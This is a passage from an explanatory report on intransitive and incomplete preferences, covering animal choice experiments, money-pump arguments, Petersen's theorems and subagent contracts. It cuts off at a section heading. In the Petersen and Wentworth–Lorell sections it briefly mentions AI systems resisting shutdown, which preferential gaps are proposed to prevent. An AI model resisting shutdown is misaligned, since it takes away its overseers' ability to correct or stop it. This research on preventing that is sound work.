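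McNamara, Trimmer and Houston published a second model in 2014, in which the animal maximizes its rate of food gain. Foods appear and disappear, and each takes a certain time to eat. A better food might turn up while the animal is eating a slow meal, but a food that it passes over may soon be gone. Nature News' *Why 'irrational' choices can be rational* (2014) reported that for some values of the foods and of their chances of appearing and vanishing, the best choices are B over A, C over B and A over C. This cycle doesn't require any change in the animal's internal state, such as its hunger. The University of Bristol's announcement of the paper, *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection*, gives the analogy of a developer who renovates and sells one house at a time. If only A and B are for sale, B may be the better purchase. But houses take different times to renovate,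 so the prospect of a third house can make A the best one to buy now.

### Jays, flies, fish and worms

These models show that selection could favour intransitive choices, but not that it has done so in any species. In 2001 the biologist Thomas Waite published an experiment on twelve free-ranging gray jays, birds that store food for the winter, in Algonquin Provincial Park in Ontario. On each visit a jay could hop into either of two wire-mesh tubes to collect raisins. Option a was one raisin 28 centimetres into the tube, option b was two raisins at 42 centimetres and option c was three at 56. Waite presumed that jays felt more at risk from predators the deeper they went into a tube. Each bird chose 50 times between each pair of options.

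On average, the jays took a over b on 71 per cent of visits and b over c on 82 per cent, but a over c on only 48 per cent. All twelve birds favoured a over b and b over c, and none had a statistically significant preference for a over c. Three seemed to prefer c to a, but not significantly after correcting for the number of tests. The jays' choices were therefore intransitive, but there was no good evidence of a full cycle, in which they would also prefer c to a.

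A simple rule of taking the nearer food unless the farther one is much bigger could explain this pattern. One extra raisin isn't worth the danger, but two may be. Waite also considered that an option's value might really depend on the other options available, but he did not claim that the intransitivity he observed was adaptive.

Alternatively, each jay may have had a transitive ranking on every visit, but one that changed from visit to visit. If a bird ranks a above b on 71 per cent of visits and b above c on 82 per cent, both must hold on at least 53 per cent of visits, so it should take a over c at least that often. The average was 48 per cent, and the shortfall could easily be chance. One jay is harder to explain this way. It took b over c on all 50 visits and a over b on 78 per cent, so it should have taken a over c on at least 78 per cent, but it did so on only 48 per cent. Even so,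 its ranking might have shifted between one set of 50 visits and the next.

Human data raise similar problems. In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober reconsidered the results of a 1969 study by the psychologist Amos Tversky and argued that there was still no unambiguous evidence that individual people have intransitive preferences.

Fruit flies' choices were much more orderly. In *Mate choice in fruit flies is rational and adaptive*, Arbuthnott and colleagues (2017) gave male flies a choice between females from different inbred strains. The ten strains made 45 pairs and 120 groups of three. If the males' preferences within each pair had been random, about 30 of those groups would have formed cycles. The researchers counted the transitive groups and compared the count with 100,000 randomized versions of the results. The males' choices put all ten strains in a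 single order, and males that chose this way also tended to produce more offspring.

The difference from the jays may lie in what the animals were choosing. If a female's value to a male is mostly the number of offspring she will produce, the other female on offer hardly affects it. Males that choose by that number then make transitive choices as a by-product, like the microbe that swims towards sugar. But mate choice can depend on context. Poissonnier, Danchin and Isabel (2024) found in *Male attractiveness in fruit flies is influenced by previous exposure of females* that a female fly's attraction to a male depends on the males she has met before.

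Experiments with only three options are less informative, because random choices are transitive three times out of four. In *Female mate choice in convict cichlids is transitive*, a study of a small tropical fish, 36 of 40 females chose transitively among three males. Random choice would give about 30 on average and would rarely give 36 or more (p = 0.016). The four females that chose intransitively were just as decisive as the others.

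Nematode worms have shown both patterns. In *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects*, worms preferred trimethylthiazole to isoamyl alcohol, isoamyl alcohol to diacetyl, and diacetyl to trimethylthiazole. The researchers ruled out the possibility that this cycle came only from pooling worms that each had a transitive ranking. They traced it to the way odours interact inside single sensory neurons, so it needn't involve any expectation about future food. They had searched for doses that would produce a robust cycle. If worms rarely meet that combination of doses in the wild, selection has had little opportunity to remove the cycle.

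The food choices of *C. elegans* worms were consistent with maximizing a utility function. *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods* describes a stricter test than most animal studies use, because the experiment varied the amounts of food as well as the kinds. Choices between pairs of single items can be transitive without showing whether the animal prefers more of a good to less.

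How much an animal loses by a mistake may matter too. In *Hunger enhances consistent economic choices in non-human primates*, monkeys chose between pairs of foods when they were sated, moderately hungry or very hungry. One monkey's choices formed several cycles when she was sated, and hunger made the monkeys' choices more consistent. A well-fed monkey loses little by taking the wrong piece of fruit, so some of these cycles may result from carelessness. The monkey with the cycles faced each pair only about twice, so a single careless choice could create a cycle.

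### Adding the future to the description

The economist Herbert Gintis told Nature News that the 2014 result was neither anomalous nor surprising. In his view, the choices only seem to violate transitivity because there are more than three options: food A when C may appear later is a different option from food A when B may appear later. *The non-Independence of superficially-Irrelevant Alternatives*, an online discussion of the paper, makes the same point that preferences can depend on what the animal expects to find later.

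The two-day forager shows that Gintis is right about the models. An animal that starts at A has a 0.96 chance of survival if it can fall back on C, and 0.56 if it can fall back on B. This difference affects the animal's performance, so even a strict rule about redescription should count starting at A with each fallback as a separate outcome. The complete plans can be ranked transitively because each has a single chance of survival. An animal's internal state can require the same treatment. *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* starts from the principle that an option's value depends jointly on its own properties and the state of the animal choosing it, so a seed for a starving bird and a seed for a well-fed one can be different outcomes.

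But this redescription also makes transitivity harder to test. Once we include the other patch in each description, no outcome appears in more than one of the three pairs, so no first-day choices could violate transitivity. To test the ranking, an experimenter would have to vary the future separately from today's offer, for example by letting the animal choose between A today with C tomorrow and B today with C tomorrow. The behavioural ecologist Tanya Latty, also quoted by Nature News, suggested training animals to forage for foods with different probabilities of disappearing and reappearing, which would partly do this.

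Redescription also assumes that fitness provides a transitive ranking. That holds for the forager because its survival depends only on food and predators. When fitness depends on competitors, one type can beat a second and the second can beat a third without the first beating the third. *Adaptive evolution of nontransitive fitness in yeast* describes yeast, infected with a "killer" virus, that evolved in the laboratory until it was less fit than its ancestor. *Frequency-dependent fitness effects are ubiquitous* reports experiments that used how two strains each did against a third to predict how they would do against each other. The predictions were wrong by around 20 per cent in several combinations, though such errors can occur even when fitness is transitive. Transitive fitness is common as well. *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, on a long-running experiment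 with the bacterium *E. coli*, cites hundreds of competitions among 21 samples from one population, with no significant departure from transitivity. Even when fitness depends on competitors, each option has an expected number of offspring in a given population, so the options can be ranked transitively within that population, though the ranking can change as the population does.

*Factors Modulating the Occurrence of the Selective-Value Effect in Tufted Capuchin Monkeys*, a study of biased choices, concludes that natural selection does not operate under principles of coherence. The models support this for choices among foods. But selection for survival can make an animal behave as if it ranked the full consequences of its choices transitively, even if it represents no such ranking. The two-day forager needs only a rule such as "start at A if C is nearby, and otherwise start at the better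 of the two patches". Its choices will appear cyclic to an observer who describes the options only as A, B and C.

The same rule could become a disadvantage if the habitat changed so that all three patches were always in reach on the second day. An animal that could reach A and B on the first day should then start at A. If it followed the rule, it would still start at B, and its chance of survival would be 0.88 instead of 0.96. Selection would therefore favour animals with transitive choices among the patches themselves.

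## An agent with preferential gaps that is offered a series of trades

The traders and foragers so far could rank any two options, even when their rankings were circular. An agent with preferential gaps can't rank some pairs, so it can be exploited in a different way. Suppose an agent prefers an apple with five cents (A+) to a plain apple (A), and has a preferential gap between an orange (B) and either version of the apple. The agent holds A+. An exploiter offers the orange in exchange, and since the agent has no preference, it may accept. The exploiter then offers the plain apple for the orange, and the agent may accept again. The agent now has the plain apple and has lost the five cents.

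*Money-Pump Arguments* calls this the Single-Souring Money Pump, because the agent ends up with a slightly worse, or soured, version of what it had. The pump doesn't work on an agent that is indifferent between A+ and the orange, because that agent prefers the orange to the plain apple and refuses the second swap. In *Why Not Subagents?*, John Wentworth and David Lorell use pizza to show that no utility function fits preferences with such a gap. Their agent prefers pepperoni to mushroom but has no preference between anchovy and either of them. If having no preference meant assigning equal utility, all three pizzas would have the same utility, and the agent couldn't prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

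In the single-sweetening pump, the mirror image of this one, the agent starts with the plain apple. A trader offers the orange for it, and then A+ for the orange. If the agent turns down the first swap, it keeps the plain apple when it could have had the apple and five cents. It forgoes a gain but loses nothing it already had.

### Three rules for choosing without a preference

How the agent fares depends on what it does when it has no preference. The most permissive rule lets it choose any option unless it prefers another one on offer. If it tosses a coin in those cases, it makes both swaps in the souring pump a quarter of the time and turns down the first swap in the sweetening pump half the time.

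Under the veto rule, the agent refuses every trade that isn't a strict improvement. It won't trade A+ for the orange, so the souring pump can't start. But it also won't trade the plain apple for the orange, so it never gains the five cents available in the sweetening pump.

In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley proposed that an agent remember the options it has turned down and never choose anything it likes less than one of them. An agent that has swapped A+ for the orange then refuses the plain apple. Memory alone doesn't help in the sweetening pump, where the agent's mistake is to refuse the first offer, before it has turned anything down. Thornley's fuller version, the Caprice Rule, also covers options still to come. The agent never follows a series of trades if it prefers the result of another series it could follow, and it chooses arbitrarily among the rest.

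| Rule | Souring pump (A+, then B, then A) | Sweetening pump (A, then B, then A+) |
|---|---|---|
| Any option not dispreferred | May lose five cents | May forgo five cents |
| Veto rule | Keeps A+ | Always forgoes five cents |
| Memory of refused options only | Ends with A+ or B | May forgo five cents |
| Full Caprice Rule | Ends with A+ or B | Ends with A+ or B |

Only the full Caprice Rule avoids both faults, and in the sweetening pump it does so by foresight. An agent with complete preferences can still fail there without foresight. If it ranks A+ above A and A above the orange, but judges each offer as though it were the last, it refuses the orange and never gets the five cents.

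Thornley also argued that the memory rule never requires an agent to choose against its preferences. Suppose the agent turns down X and then has to choose between Y and Z. The rule forbids Y if the agent likes Y less than X. This would force the agent to choose against its preferences only if it likes Z even less than Y. But then, by transitivity, it also likes Z less than X, so an agent that could foresee this would have taken X in the first place.

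The argument assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows which trades are coming and that it can predict its own later choices. Without that knowledge, the rule can forbid every option the agent has. Suppose it has swapped A+ for the orange, the orange rots, and someone unexpectedly offers it either a plain apple or a bruised one. It likes both less than the A+ it turned down, so the rule forbids both. A workable rule has to let the agent take the plain apple, which is the better of the two.

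### Is a refused option a sunk cost?

Gustafsson doesn't base his argument for completeness on the souring pump. The agent's preferences allow it to refuse at either step, and if it stops at the orange, the exploiter has only traded an orange for an apple and five cents. He also thinks that a cautious agent would refuse the first swap, because accepting it can't lead to anything the agent prefers to A+ and could lead to something it likes less.

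But this caution makes the agent vulnerable to another scheme, which Gustafsson calls the Precaution Money Pump. The agent holds an apple, and an exploiter makes up to four offers, stopping as soon as the agent accepts one:

1. Keep the apple for a penny.
2. Keep the apple for two pennies.
3. Swap the apple for an orange.
4. Swap the apple and a penny for an orange.

If the agent reaches the last offer, it could accept or refuse. Refusing the third offer might therefore leave it with the orange minus a penny, which is worse than the orange, and can't get it anything it prefers to the orange. So a cautious agent would accept the third offer. At the second offer, it is in effect choosing between the apple minus two pennies and the orange, and it could choose either. Refusing the first offer might therefore cost it two pennies instead of one, so it accepts and pays a penny for an apple it could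 have kept for free.

This reasoning fails if the agent remembers the options it has refused. It won't pay two pennies after refusing to pay one, and it won't pay a penny for an orange after turning down the free one. If it knows this about itself, it can see that refusing the first offer will leave it with the apple or the orange for free, so it has no reason to pay.

Gustafsson's argument therefore also needs what he calls Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that what it is rational to choose now depends only on what the agent can still get. On this view, the A+ that the agent turned down shouldn't affect whether it accepts a plain apple now. Whether or not this is true of rational choice, an agent that uses past offers to choose between options when it prefers neither keeps its penny. It never has to choose something it likes less, whereas a trader with cyclic preferences must do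 so at some point to stick to a plan.

### Petersen's theorems

Sami Petersen combined memory and foresight in a single rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, and proved several theorems about it in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023). Petersen became interested in the question because of proposals to give AI systems preferential gaps so that they don't resist shutdown. Such systems would be of little use if the gaps made them incompetent.

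The rule builds on Strong Maximality, a rule for single choices that Bradley proposed in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015). The agent first eliminates every option it likes less than another one on offer. It then eliminates any option it finds exactly as good as an eliminated one. Suppose it prefers X to Y, is indifferent between Y and Z, and has a gap between X and Z. A rule with only the first step would allow X or Z, but Strong Maximality allows only X, because the agent finds Z exactly as good as Y, which it has eliminated.

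Bradley showed that this procedure always leaves something to choose if and only if the agent's preferences are Suzumura consistent, meaning that there is no chain of options in which the agent ranks each at least as high as the next but strictly prefers the last to the first. This condition is weaker than transitivity because it allows a preferential gap between the first and last options.

Dynamic Strong Maximality applies the same test to whole plans. At each choice, the agent considers the plans that pass Strong Maximality. It drops any of these that it ruled out earlier, provided that another of them was acceptable at that time. In the souring pump, ending with the plain apple fails at the start because A+ is available, while ending with the orange passes. When the exploiter later offers the plain apple for the orange, the agent has no preference between them, so it keeps the orange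 because of its earlier assessment. The agent uses that assessment only to choose between plans that pass now, so if it has the rotten orange, it can take the plain apple.

Petersen calls an agent invulnerable if its preferences never force it into a sure loss and its decision rule never allows it to accept a sure loss or pass up a sure gain. When there is no uncertainty, Suzumura consistency and Strong Maximality are enough to prevent forced losses, even if the agent never looks ahead. The agent needs the dynamic rule and knowledge of the trades ahead to avoid losses and missed gains that its preferences allow but don't force.

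The theorems cover different ways of planning. An agent might choose the plan that looks best now and reconsider at every step, without asking whether it will stick to the plan. If it follows the dynamic rule, any plan it finds acceptable stays acceptable along the way, and any continuation it later finds acceptable was acceptable at the start. So it never ends up with something it likes less than another outcome it could have reached. An agent that predicts its own later choices and reasons backwards gets the same guarantee from the dynamic rule, though not from Strong Maximality alone. An agent that always carries out the plan it commits to gets the guarantee almost by definition.

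The results extend to chance events if the agent's preferences stay fixed and it values a plan by what the plan prescribes after each possible event. For the agent that reconsiders at every step, but not the one that reasons backwards, the probability of an event must also not depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. Wentworth had objected that arguments of this kind rely on small decision trees, which are a poor model of real environments, where an agent has many opportunities to trade and doesn't know which will come up. Petersen replied that the theorems hold for trees of any size, as long as the agent can represent its situation as a tree, with probabilities for the offers it is unsure of.

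That uncertainty can make it reasonable to refuse the orange in the sweetening pump. If the agent thinks there is an even chance that the offer of A+ will follow, swapping the plain apple for the orange is a gamble between A+ and the orange. The agent may well have a preferential gap between that gamble and the plain apple, so it may keep the apple. It will sometimes miss out on five cents, but it hasn't passed up a sure gain.

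### Trammelling

An agent that breaks ties by looking back at earlier options could, after enough choices, behave as if it had no preferential gaps. Petersen calls this trammelling. If trammelling went far enough, exploiters could in effect produce complete preferences by selecting for agents that remember earlier options.

When the agent knows all the trades in advance, Petersen argues that trammelling doesn't occur. The agent in the souring pump always refuses to swap its orange for A, the plain apple, but only because A was never acceptable. It was choosing among A+, A and the orange from the beginning. It was free to end up with A+ or the orange, and it still is if it faces the same trades again. Petersen compares it to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare hay with water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict what it will eat, but it still chose arbitrarily.

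Wentworth objected, in the discussion under *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, that this only moves all the trammelling to the first moment, because the agent picks a plan and from then on acts as though it had complete preferences that fit the plan. Petersen replied that trammelling should mean that the range of acceptable options shrinks, and that picking one of those options doesn't shrink the range.

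Their disagreement is partly about the word, but an agent with preferential gaps does behave differently from an indifferent one across more than one series of trades. If offered A, A+ and the orange, the agent with a gap may take A+ or the orange. An agent with complete preferences could do the same if it were indifferent between those two. But if both are offered A+, the orange and the orange with five cents, the indifferent agent always takes the orange with five cents, while the agent with a gap may still take A+. A selection process could therefore distinguish them by testing them on many different series, but not on just one.

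Trammelling does occur when offers come as a surprise. Suppose the agent chooses between A+ and the orange, expecting no further offers, and takes the orange. Someone then offers it the plain apple. If it wants to avoid ending up with less than it could have had, it will reliably keep the orange, even though it has a gap between the orange and the plain apple and never compared the two as part of one plan.

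Petersen proved some limits on this trammelling in cases without chance events. If a surprise only rearranges options that the agent already knew about, there is no trammelling. If new options appear and preferences are transitive, the agent still chooses arbitrarily among options that it can't compare with each other, provided it prefers nothing else to any of them. If the options divide into classes, with no gaps within a class and a gap between any two options from different classes, the agent always chooses arbitrarily among at least as many options as there are classes.

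These limits allow a lot of trammelling. With apples, oranges and pears in ten grades each, there are 300 pairs of different fruits, and the theorem protects only the three pairs formed by the best apple, the best orange and the best pear. Ordinary gaps don't satisfy the theorem's assumption either. If adding a thousand dollars to the apple would make the agent prefer it to the orange, the agent can compare the orange with the apple plus the money, and the apple plus the money with the plain apple, but not the orange with the plain apple. If every option has a version with one more dollar, the agent prefers some other option to each one, so the weaker condition of the earlier result also fails.

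The extent of trammelling depends on which options the agent has turned down. If it gave up a grade 7 apple for an orange, it will refuse to swap that orange for a grade 6 apple but may still swap it for a grade 8 apple. The options it has turned down set a minimum grade for each kind of fruit, and its preferential gaps remain among fruit above those minimums. An agent that had turned down excellent examples of every kind would have little freedom left among ordinary ones.

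### When the fruit depends on a coin

Gaps cause a different kind of trouble when the agent chooses between gambles. The philosopher Caspar Hare described a puzzle known as opaque sweetening. The version in Francis and Gustafsson (2025), *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, concerns someone who has a gap between becoming a lawyer, which pays better, and becoming a poet, which is more fulfilling. An extra dollar of salary doesn't close the gap. A fair coin decides which career they get:

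| Gamble | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| No sweetening | Lawyer | Poet |
| Flipped sweetening | Poet + $1 | Lawyer + $1 |

The gambles give the same chances of each career, but flipped sweetening always adds a dollar. Under a principle called stochastic dominance, the person should therefore prefer it, because for each outcome of the other gamble it gives an equally likely outcome that they prefer. But however the coin lands, the person will have no preference between the two results, so under a rival principle, statewise maximality, they needn't prefer flipped sweetening.

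Francis and Gustafsson side with stochastic dominance. One objection is that we may defer to our better-informed selves, and a person who knew how the coin had landed wouldn't prefer flipped sweetening. They reply that we can't always defer. Suppose one gamble adds sugar to your coffee on heads and another adds it on tails. You know that once the coin lands you will prefer one gamble's result to the other's, but until then you should be indifferent between the gambles.

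Another argument is that gambles matter only for their outcomes, so there is no reason to prefer a gamble that can't yield a preferred outcome. Francis and Gustafsson answer that the person cares about money and fulfilment, not about overall rankings as such. The two gambles do equally well on fulfilment, and flipped sweetening does better on money.

The person also cannot safely compare gambles using only the events in which they have a preference. Consider three gambles on three equally likely events. The first gives A+, B and A in that order, the second A, A+ and B, and the third B, A and A+. Comparing any two of them event by event gives two gaps and one clear preference. Under this rule, the person would prefer the first gamble to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first. An exploiter could then run the ordinary money pump on them.

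Francis and Gustafsson's positive argument relies on transitivity, the sure-thing principle and the claim that only the chances of outcomes matter, at least where gaps play no part. The argument depends on whether the person cares which side of the coin goes with which career. If they don't, the option with no sweetening is just as good as a gamble that gives poet on heads and lawyer on tails. Flipped sweetening is better than that gamble by a dollar whichever way the coin lands, so by transitivity it is better than no sweetening.

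A selection process would also favor taking flipped sweetening, if the choice came up often enough. Suppose the options are an apple and an orange instead of the careers, and the sweetening is a penny instead of a dollar. Over a thousand flips, an agent that always takes no sweetening gets about 500 of each fruit. An agent that always takes flipped sweetening also gets about 500 of each, usually to within a few dozen, plus a thousand pennies. Remembering refused options wouldn't help the first agent, because after each flip it has a fruit that it likes no less than the one it would have had.

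It could avoid the loss without filling the gap. The agent from the start of this report, which has two utility functions and prefers an option when it does better on both, already prefers flipped sweetening because the extra money raises the expected utility on each scale. Other proposed remedies also leave the gaps in place and change how the agent handles them. Hare's own proposal, prospectism, permits an option if it has the highest expected utility on at least one way of filling in the agent's gaps. Martin Peterson found what he called a weak money pump against prospectism, and *Ensemble Prospectism* (Kaivanto 2016) offers a refinement meant to be immune.

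### What exploiters would select for

Suppose some traders in a population have gaps and others don't, and those with gaps follow different rules for choosing. An exploiter may profit little from the souring pump as it stands, as Gustafsson points out, but one who doesn't care which fruit it holds can charge a penny for every swap. The agent gives up its apple and a penny for an orange, then the orange and a penny for an apple, and so on. As long as the gap is wide enough that a penny or two doesn't close it, the permissive rule allows every swap, and the agent gets steadily poorer.

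If the agent tosses a coin each time, it loses three pennies on average over six offers. The trader with cyclic preferences loses the same amount in one round of three trades. So if exploiters turn up equally often, selection works against both at the same rate.

An exploiter can keep offering trades and see which ones the agent accepts, so it doesn't have to work out where the gaps are. Working that out could be difficult. *Are People Maximizing an Incomplete Preference?* (Ribeiro and Cajueiro, 2025) reports that testing whether choices fit an incomplete preference is computationally hard when the observer can't choose the options on offer, though an exploiter can choose them.

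An agent with memory pays at most one penny in such a series. It may trade the apple and a penny for an orange, but it then refuses to pay a second penny to go back to an apple, because it likes that outcome less than keeping the first apple, an option it already turned down. Under the veto rule, the agent pays nothing because it never makes the first swap. Complete preferences offer no extra protection, since a trader who values an orange at ten pennies more than an apple will willingly pay up to ten pennies for the swap.

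Exploiters therefore select against the permissive rule, while traders with complete preferences, with gaps and a memory, or with gaps and a veto survive. Opportunities like the sweetening pump put the veto rule at a disadvantage, but they favour foresight, which an agent can have with or without gaps. By the test of whether an easier repair could prevent the loss, exploiters produce completeness only if the repair is harder to acquire than complete preferences.

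It might be harder, because memory takes resources. Memory spreads only if it takes fewer resources than exploiters would, and complete preferences then replace it only if they take fewer still. An agent trading fruit needs little memory. Its preferences are transitive, so anything it likes less than a worse apple it also likes less than the best one, and it only has to remember the best apple and the best orange it has turned down. That takes one number for each kind of fruit. An agent with complete preferences needs one number fewer, because it only has to know how much each kind is worth in terms of the others.

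The memory doesn't have to last long either. If the agent forgets everything after ten offers, the exploiter can take at most one penny every ten offers, compared with an average of five from an agent with no memory. Even a short and unreliable memory removes most of the loss, so selection could improve memory gradually. If even a short memory takes too many resources, an agent can use the veto rule instead, which requires no memory.

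An agent with preferential gaps has to remember more when options differ in many respects. If it is choosing among jobs that vary in pay, hours, distance and interest, it may turn down dozens of them without any one being better than another in every respect, and it would have to remember them all. An agent that combined the four respects into one score could forget every job it had refused, and it would need only one comparison for each new offer. Where resources are tight, selection would then favour the single score because it saves memory, and complete preferences would be a by-product, as they were for the microbe that follows the sugar.

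Whether a single scale is simpler to build also depends on what already exists. A designer who has two utility functions can simplify the agent by giving each a fixed weight and adding them, which removes the need for a special rule for gaps. An animal like the mule, which has separate mechanisms for hunger and thirst, would need an additional mechanism connecting the two to put hay and water on one scale.

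The mule does have a reason to acquire such a mechanism, unrelated to exploiters. Suppose every option has a value for survival, and A+ is worth more than A. Then the orange can't be worth the same as both. If an agent tosses a coin to choose between the orange and A, and does the same for the orange and A+, it has an expected loss in at least one of the choices, and its expected losses add up to at least half the difference between A+ and A. Memory can't prevent this, because either choice may be the first the agent makes.

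This pressure closes gaps only between options that occur together, and it weakens as the difference in survival value shrinks. It also favours accuracy more than completeness. If A+ has more survival value than the orange, an agent that always takes the orange has no gap between the two, but it does worse than an agent that chooses by tossing a coin.

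## An agent with preferential gaps that can bind its future choices

An agent that follows the veto rule keeps what it has unless an offer is a strict improvement. *Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019) describes such an agent as a committee of subagents, each with a utility function. The committee accepts a trade only if no member objects. In Wentworth's example, one member wants pepperoni on the pizza and doesn't care about mushrooms, while the other wants mushrooms and doesn't care about pepperoni. The committee will swap a plain cheese pizza for one with either topping, and a pizza with either topping for one with both. But it won't swap a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one, or the reverse.

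Wentworth argued that a committee of this kind can represent any acyclic preferences over a finite number of options. An agent with complete preferences needs only one member. With more members, what the agent ends up with can depend on what it got first. His main example was financial markets. Outsiders find it very hard to take money from a market for nothing, but what the market will buy or sell depends on how wealth is spread among its traders, and the traders never spontaneously redistribute it. Wentworth expected evolution and competition to remove systems that others can exploit, but saw little reason for them to remove this dependence on history. If he was right, selection would do little to make agents' preferences complete.

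### Agreeing before the offers arrive

Nate Soares persuaded him that such a committee wastes opportunities. In *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, Soares (2023) imagines a market with two traders, Alice and Bob. One offer would take a pepper from Alice and give Bob two mushrooms. Another would give Alice three peppers and take two mushrooms from Bob. Alice vetoes the first and Bob vetoes the second. If they accepted both offers and Alice then gave Bob a pepper, each would have one more pepper than before.

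Soares added that the traders don't need to pay each other if they can agree before they know which offer is coming. To see how this works, take the agent with one utility function for comfort and another for safety, and give each function to a subagent with a veto. On wet days, someone offers the agent a trade that adds 3 units of comfort and costs 1 unit of safety. On dry days, the offer adds 3 units of safety and costs 1 unit of comfort. Tomorrow is equally likely to be wet or dry. The agent has four possible plans:

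| Plan | Expected comfort | Expected safety |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse both trades | 0 | 0 |
| Accept only the wet-day trade | +1.5 | −0.5 |
| Accept only the dry-day trade | −0.5 | +1.5 |
| Accept both trades | +1 | +1 |

The vetoes produce the first plan, because each trade makes one subagent worse off. If the chance of a wet day is one half and the subagents agree today to accept whichever trade comes, each expects to gain 1 unit. More generally, if the chance is p, the comfort subagent expects to gain 4p − 1 units and the safety subagent 3 − 4p, so both expect to gain only when p is between a quarter and three quarters.

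Under this agreement, the agent acts as if it maximized the sum of the two utilities, since each trade adds 3 and subtracts 1. Other weights also fit. If comfort has weight w and safety has weight 1 − w, the agent accepts the wet-day trade when 3w > 1 − w and the dry-day trade when 3(1 − w) > w. Any w between 1/4 and 3/4 therefore leads to the same choices.

The plain sum also depends on the units. If we measure safety on a scale ten times finer, the wet-day trade adds 3 units of comfort and removes 10 units of safety, so an agent that maximized the plain sum would refuse it, even though the trade itself is the same. Soares accepted that the subagents' utility functions can't by themselves determine how to combine them. The subagents need something else to decide that, such as a shared idea of what is fair.

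### Completing preferences by contract

Wentworth and Lorell developed this argument in *Why Not Subagents?*, partly in response to Thornley's proposal to use preferential gaps to make AI systems accept shutdown. In their example, a committee of two, John and David, has to share a pizza. John assigns a utility of 1 to anchovy, 2 to mushroom and 3 to pepperoni. David assigns 1 to mushroom, 2 to pepperoni and 3 to anchovy. John therefore vetoes swapping mushroom for anchovy, and David vetoes swapping anchovy for pepperoni, although both prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

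They could both give up these vetoes, but the bargain might be lopsided. Suppose they expect 20 chances to swap mushroom for anchovy and 60 to swap anchovy for pepperoni. Without vetoes, David would gain 2 units on each of the first 20 swaps and lose 1 on each of the other 60, for a net loss of 20 units.

Wentworth and Lorell solve this with a lottery. When John and David sign the contract, John gives up his veto for certain and David gives up his with a probability of one third. On average, 20 mushroom pizzas then become anchovy and 20 anchovy pizzas become pepperoni. The expected number of anchovy pizzas stays the same, so in effect 20 mushroom pizzas become pepperoni. John and David each expect to gain 20 units.

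If David loses his veto in the lottery, the committee ranks pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom. If he keeps it, the committee still has no preference between pepperoni and anchovy, but it now prefers both to mushroom. A utility function can represent this gap as a tie. Wentworth and Lorell call preferences strongly incomplete when the agent prefers one option to another and has no preference between a third option and either of them. They argue that strongly incomplete preferences always allow an improving contract, so a committee that keeps making such contracts will end up with preferences that fit a utility function, unless bargaining breaks down.

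This conclusion depends on the list of options staying fixed. Suppose David has kept his veto and someone then offers pepperoni with five cents back. David still prefers anchovy, so he vetoes the swap. The committee now prefers pepperoni with five cents to plain pepperoni but has no preference between either of them and anchovy. Its preferences are therefore strongly incomplete again, and it would need a new contract.

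### From undominated plans to weighted sums

The agreement about wet and dry days is an instance of a general result. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, consider an agent, such as a robot, that acts on behalf of two principals with different utility functions. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy is better for one principal without being worse for the other. They assume that the agent can also choose between policies at random. Every Pareto-optimal policy then maximizes

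w₁ · E₁(U₁) + w₂ · E₂(U₂)

for some weights w₁ and w₂ that are zero or more and add up to 1. Here E₁(U₁) is the utility that the first principal expects from the policy, and E₂(U₂) is the utility that the second expects.

The proof represents each policy as a point, with the first principal's expected utility on one axis and the second's on the other. Choosing at random between two policies gives the points on the line segment between them, so the set of achievable points has no dents in its edge. At any Pareto-optimal point, some straight line touches the set and has the whole set on one side, and the slope of that line gives the weights.

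The result fails without random choice. Suppose the only policies give the two principals (4, 0), (0, 4) or (1, 1). No policy is better than another for both principals, but (1, 1) maximizes no weighted sum. For any weights that sum to 1, it scores 1, while one of the other two scores at least 2. If the agent can toss a coin between those two, each principal gets an expected 2, so the coin toss dominates (1, 1).

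Critch and Russell state the result in both directions, but the converse holds only if both weights are positive. If the weight on safety is zero, a policy could maximize the weighted sum while giving up safety for no gain in comfort.

The proof of the complete class theorem uses similar geometry, with possible states of the world instead of principals and probabilities instead of weights. Critch and Russell make this connection explicit by treating the weights as the odds of a coin toss that decides which principal's problem the agent faces.

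### Does anything fix the weights?

The result guarantees that some weights fit an undominated policy in a given decision problem. Lasting completeness also requires the same weights to fit what the agent does in other problems.

Suppose that on Monday the comfort and safety subagents can have either 4 units of comfort and 1 of safety, or 2 of each. On Tuesday they can have either 1 unit of comfort and 4 of safety, or 2 of each. If they settle each day separately and always share equally, they take 2 of each each day and finish with 4 of each. Monday's choice maximizes a weighted sum of comfort and safety only if comfort gets at most a third of the total weight, and Tuesday's only if it gets at least two thirds. So no single utility function of this form fits both choices, although each choice fits one on its own. The subagents would have finished with 5 of each if they had taken the other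 option on both days.

If they make one plan on Sunday for both days, they can avoid this loss. Making one plan also fixes the weights, because any plan that is undominated over the two days uses the same weights on both. But if Tuesday's options come as a surprise, there was nothing wrong with Monday's choice when they made it, and by Tuesday they can't change it.

Even a joint plan may not determine the weights exactly. The agreement about wet and dry days is consistent with any weight on comfort between a quarter and three quarters. If someone offers the agent 2 units of comfort in exchange for 1 of safety, it should accept if the weight on comfort is more than a third, but the weight could be higher or lower than that under the agreement. Each extra trade that the subagents plan for can narrow the range. To remove all the gaps this way, they would have to agree in advance on enough trades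 to compare all the options the agent might ever face.

Differences in belief can also change the weights. In Critch and Russell's example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each gets a utility of 20 from half a cake and 30 from a whole one. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will be green. Neither cares about the colour, but both would like the robot to give Alice the whole cake if it is red and Bob the whole cake if it is green, since each then expects 27 instead of 20. To carry out this plan by maximizing a weighted sum of their utilities, the robot has to look at the cake and then give more weight to whoever predicted its colour better. It can't fix the weights beforehand, as it could if Alice and Bob had the same beliefs.

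### Plans without contracts, and contracts that fail

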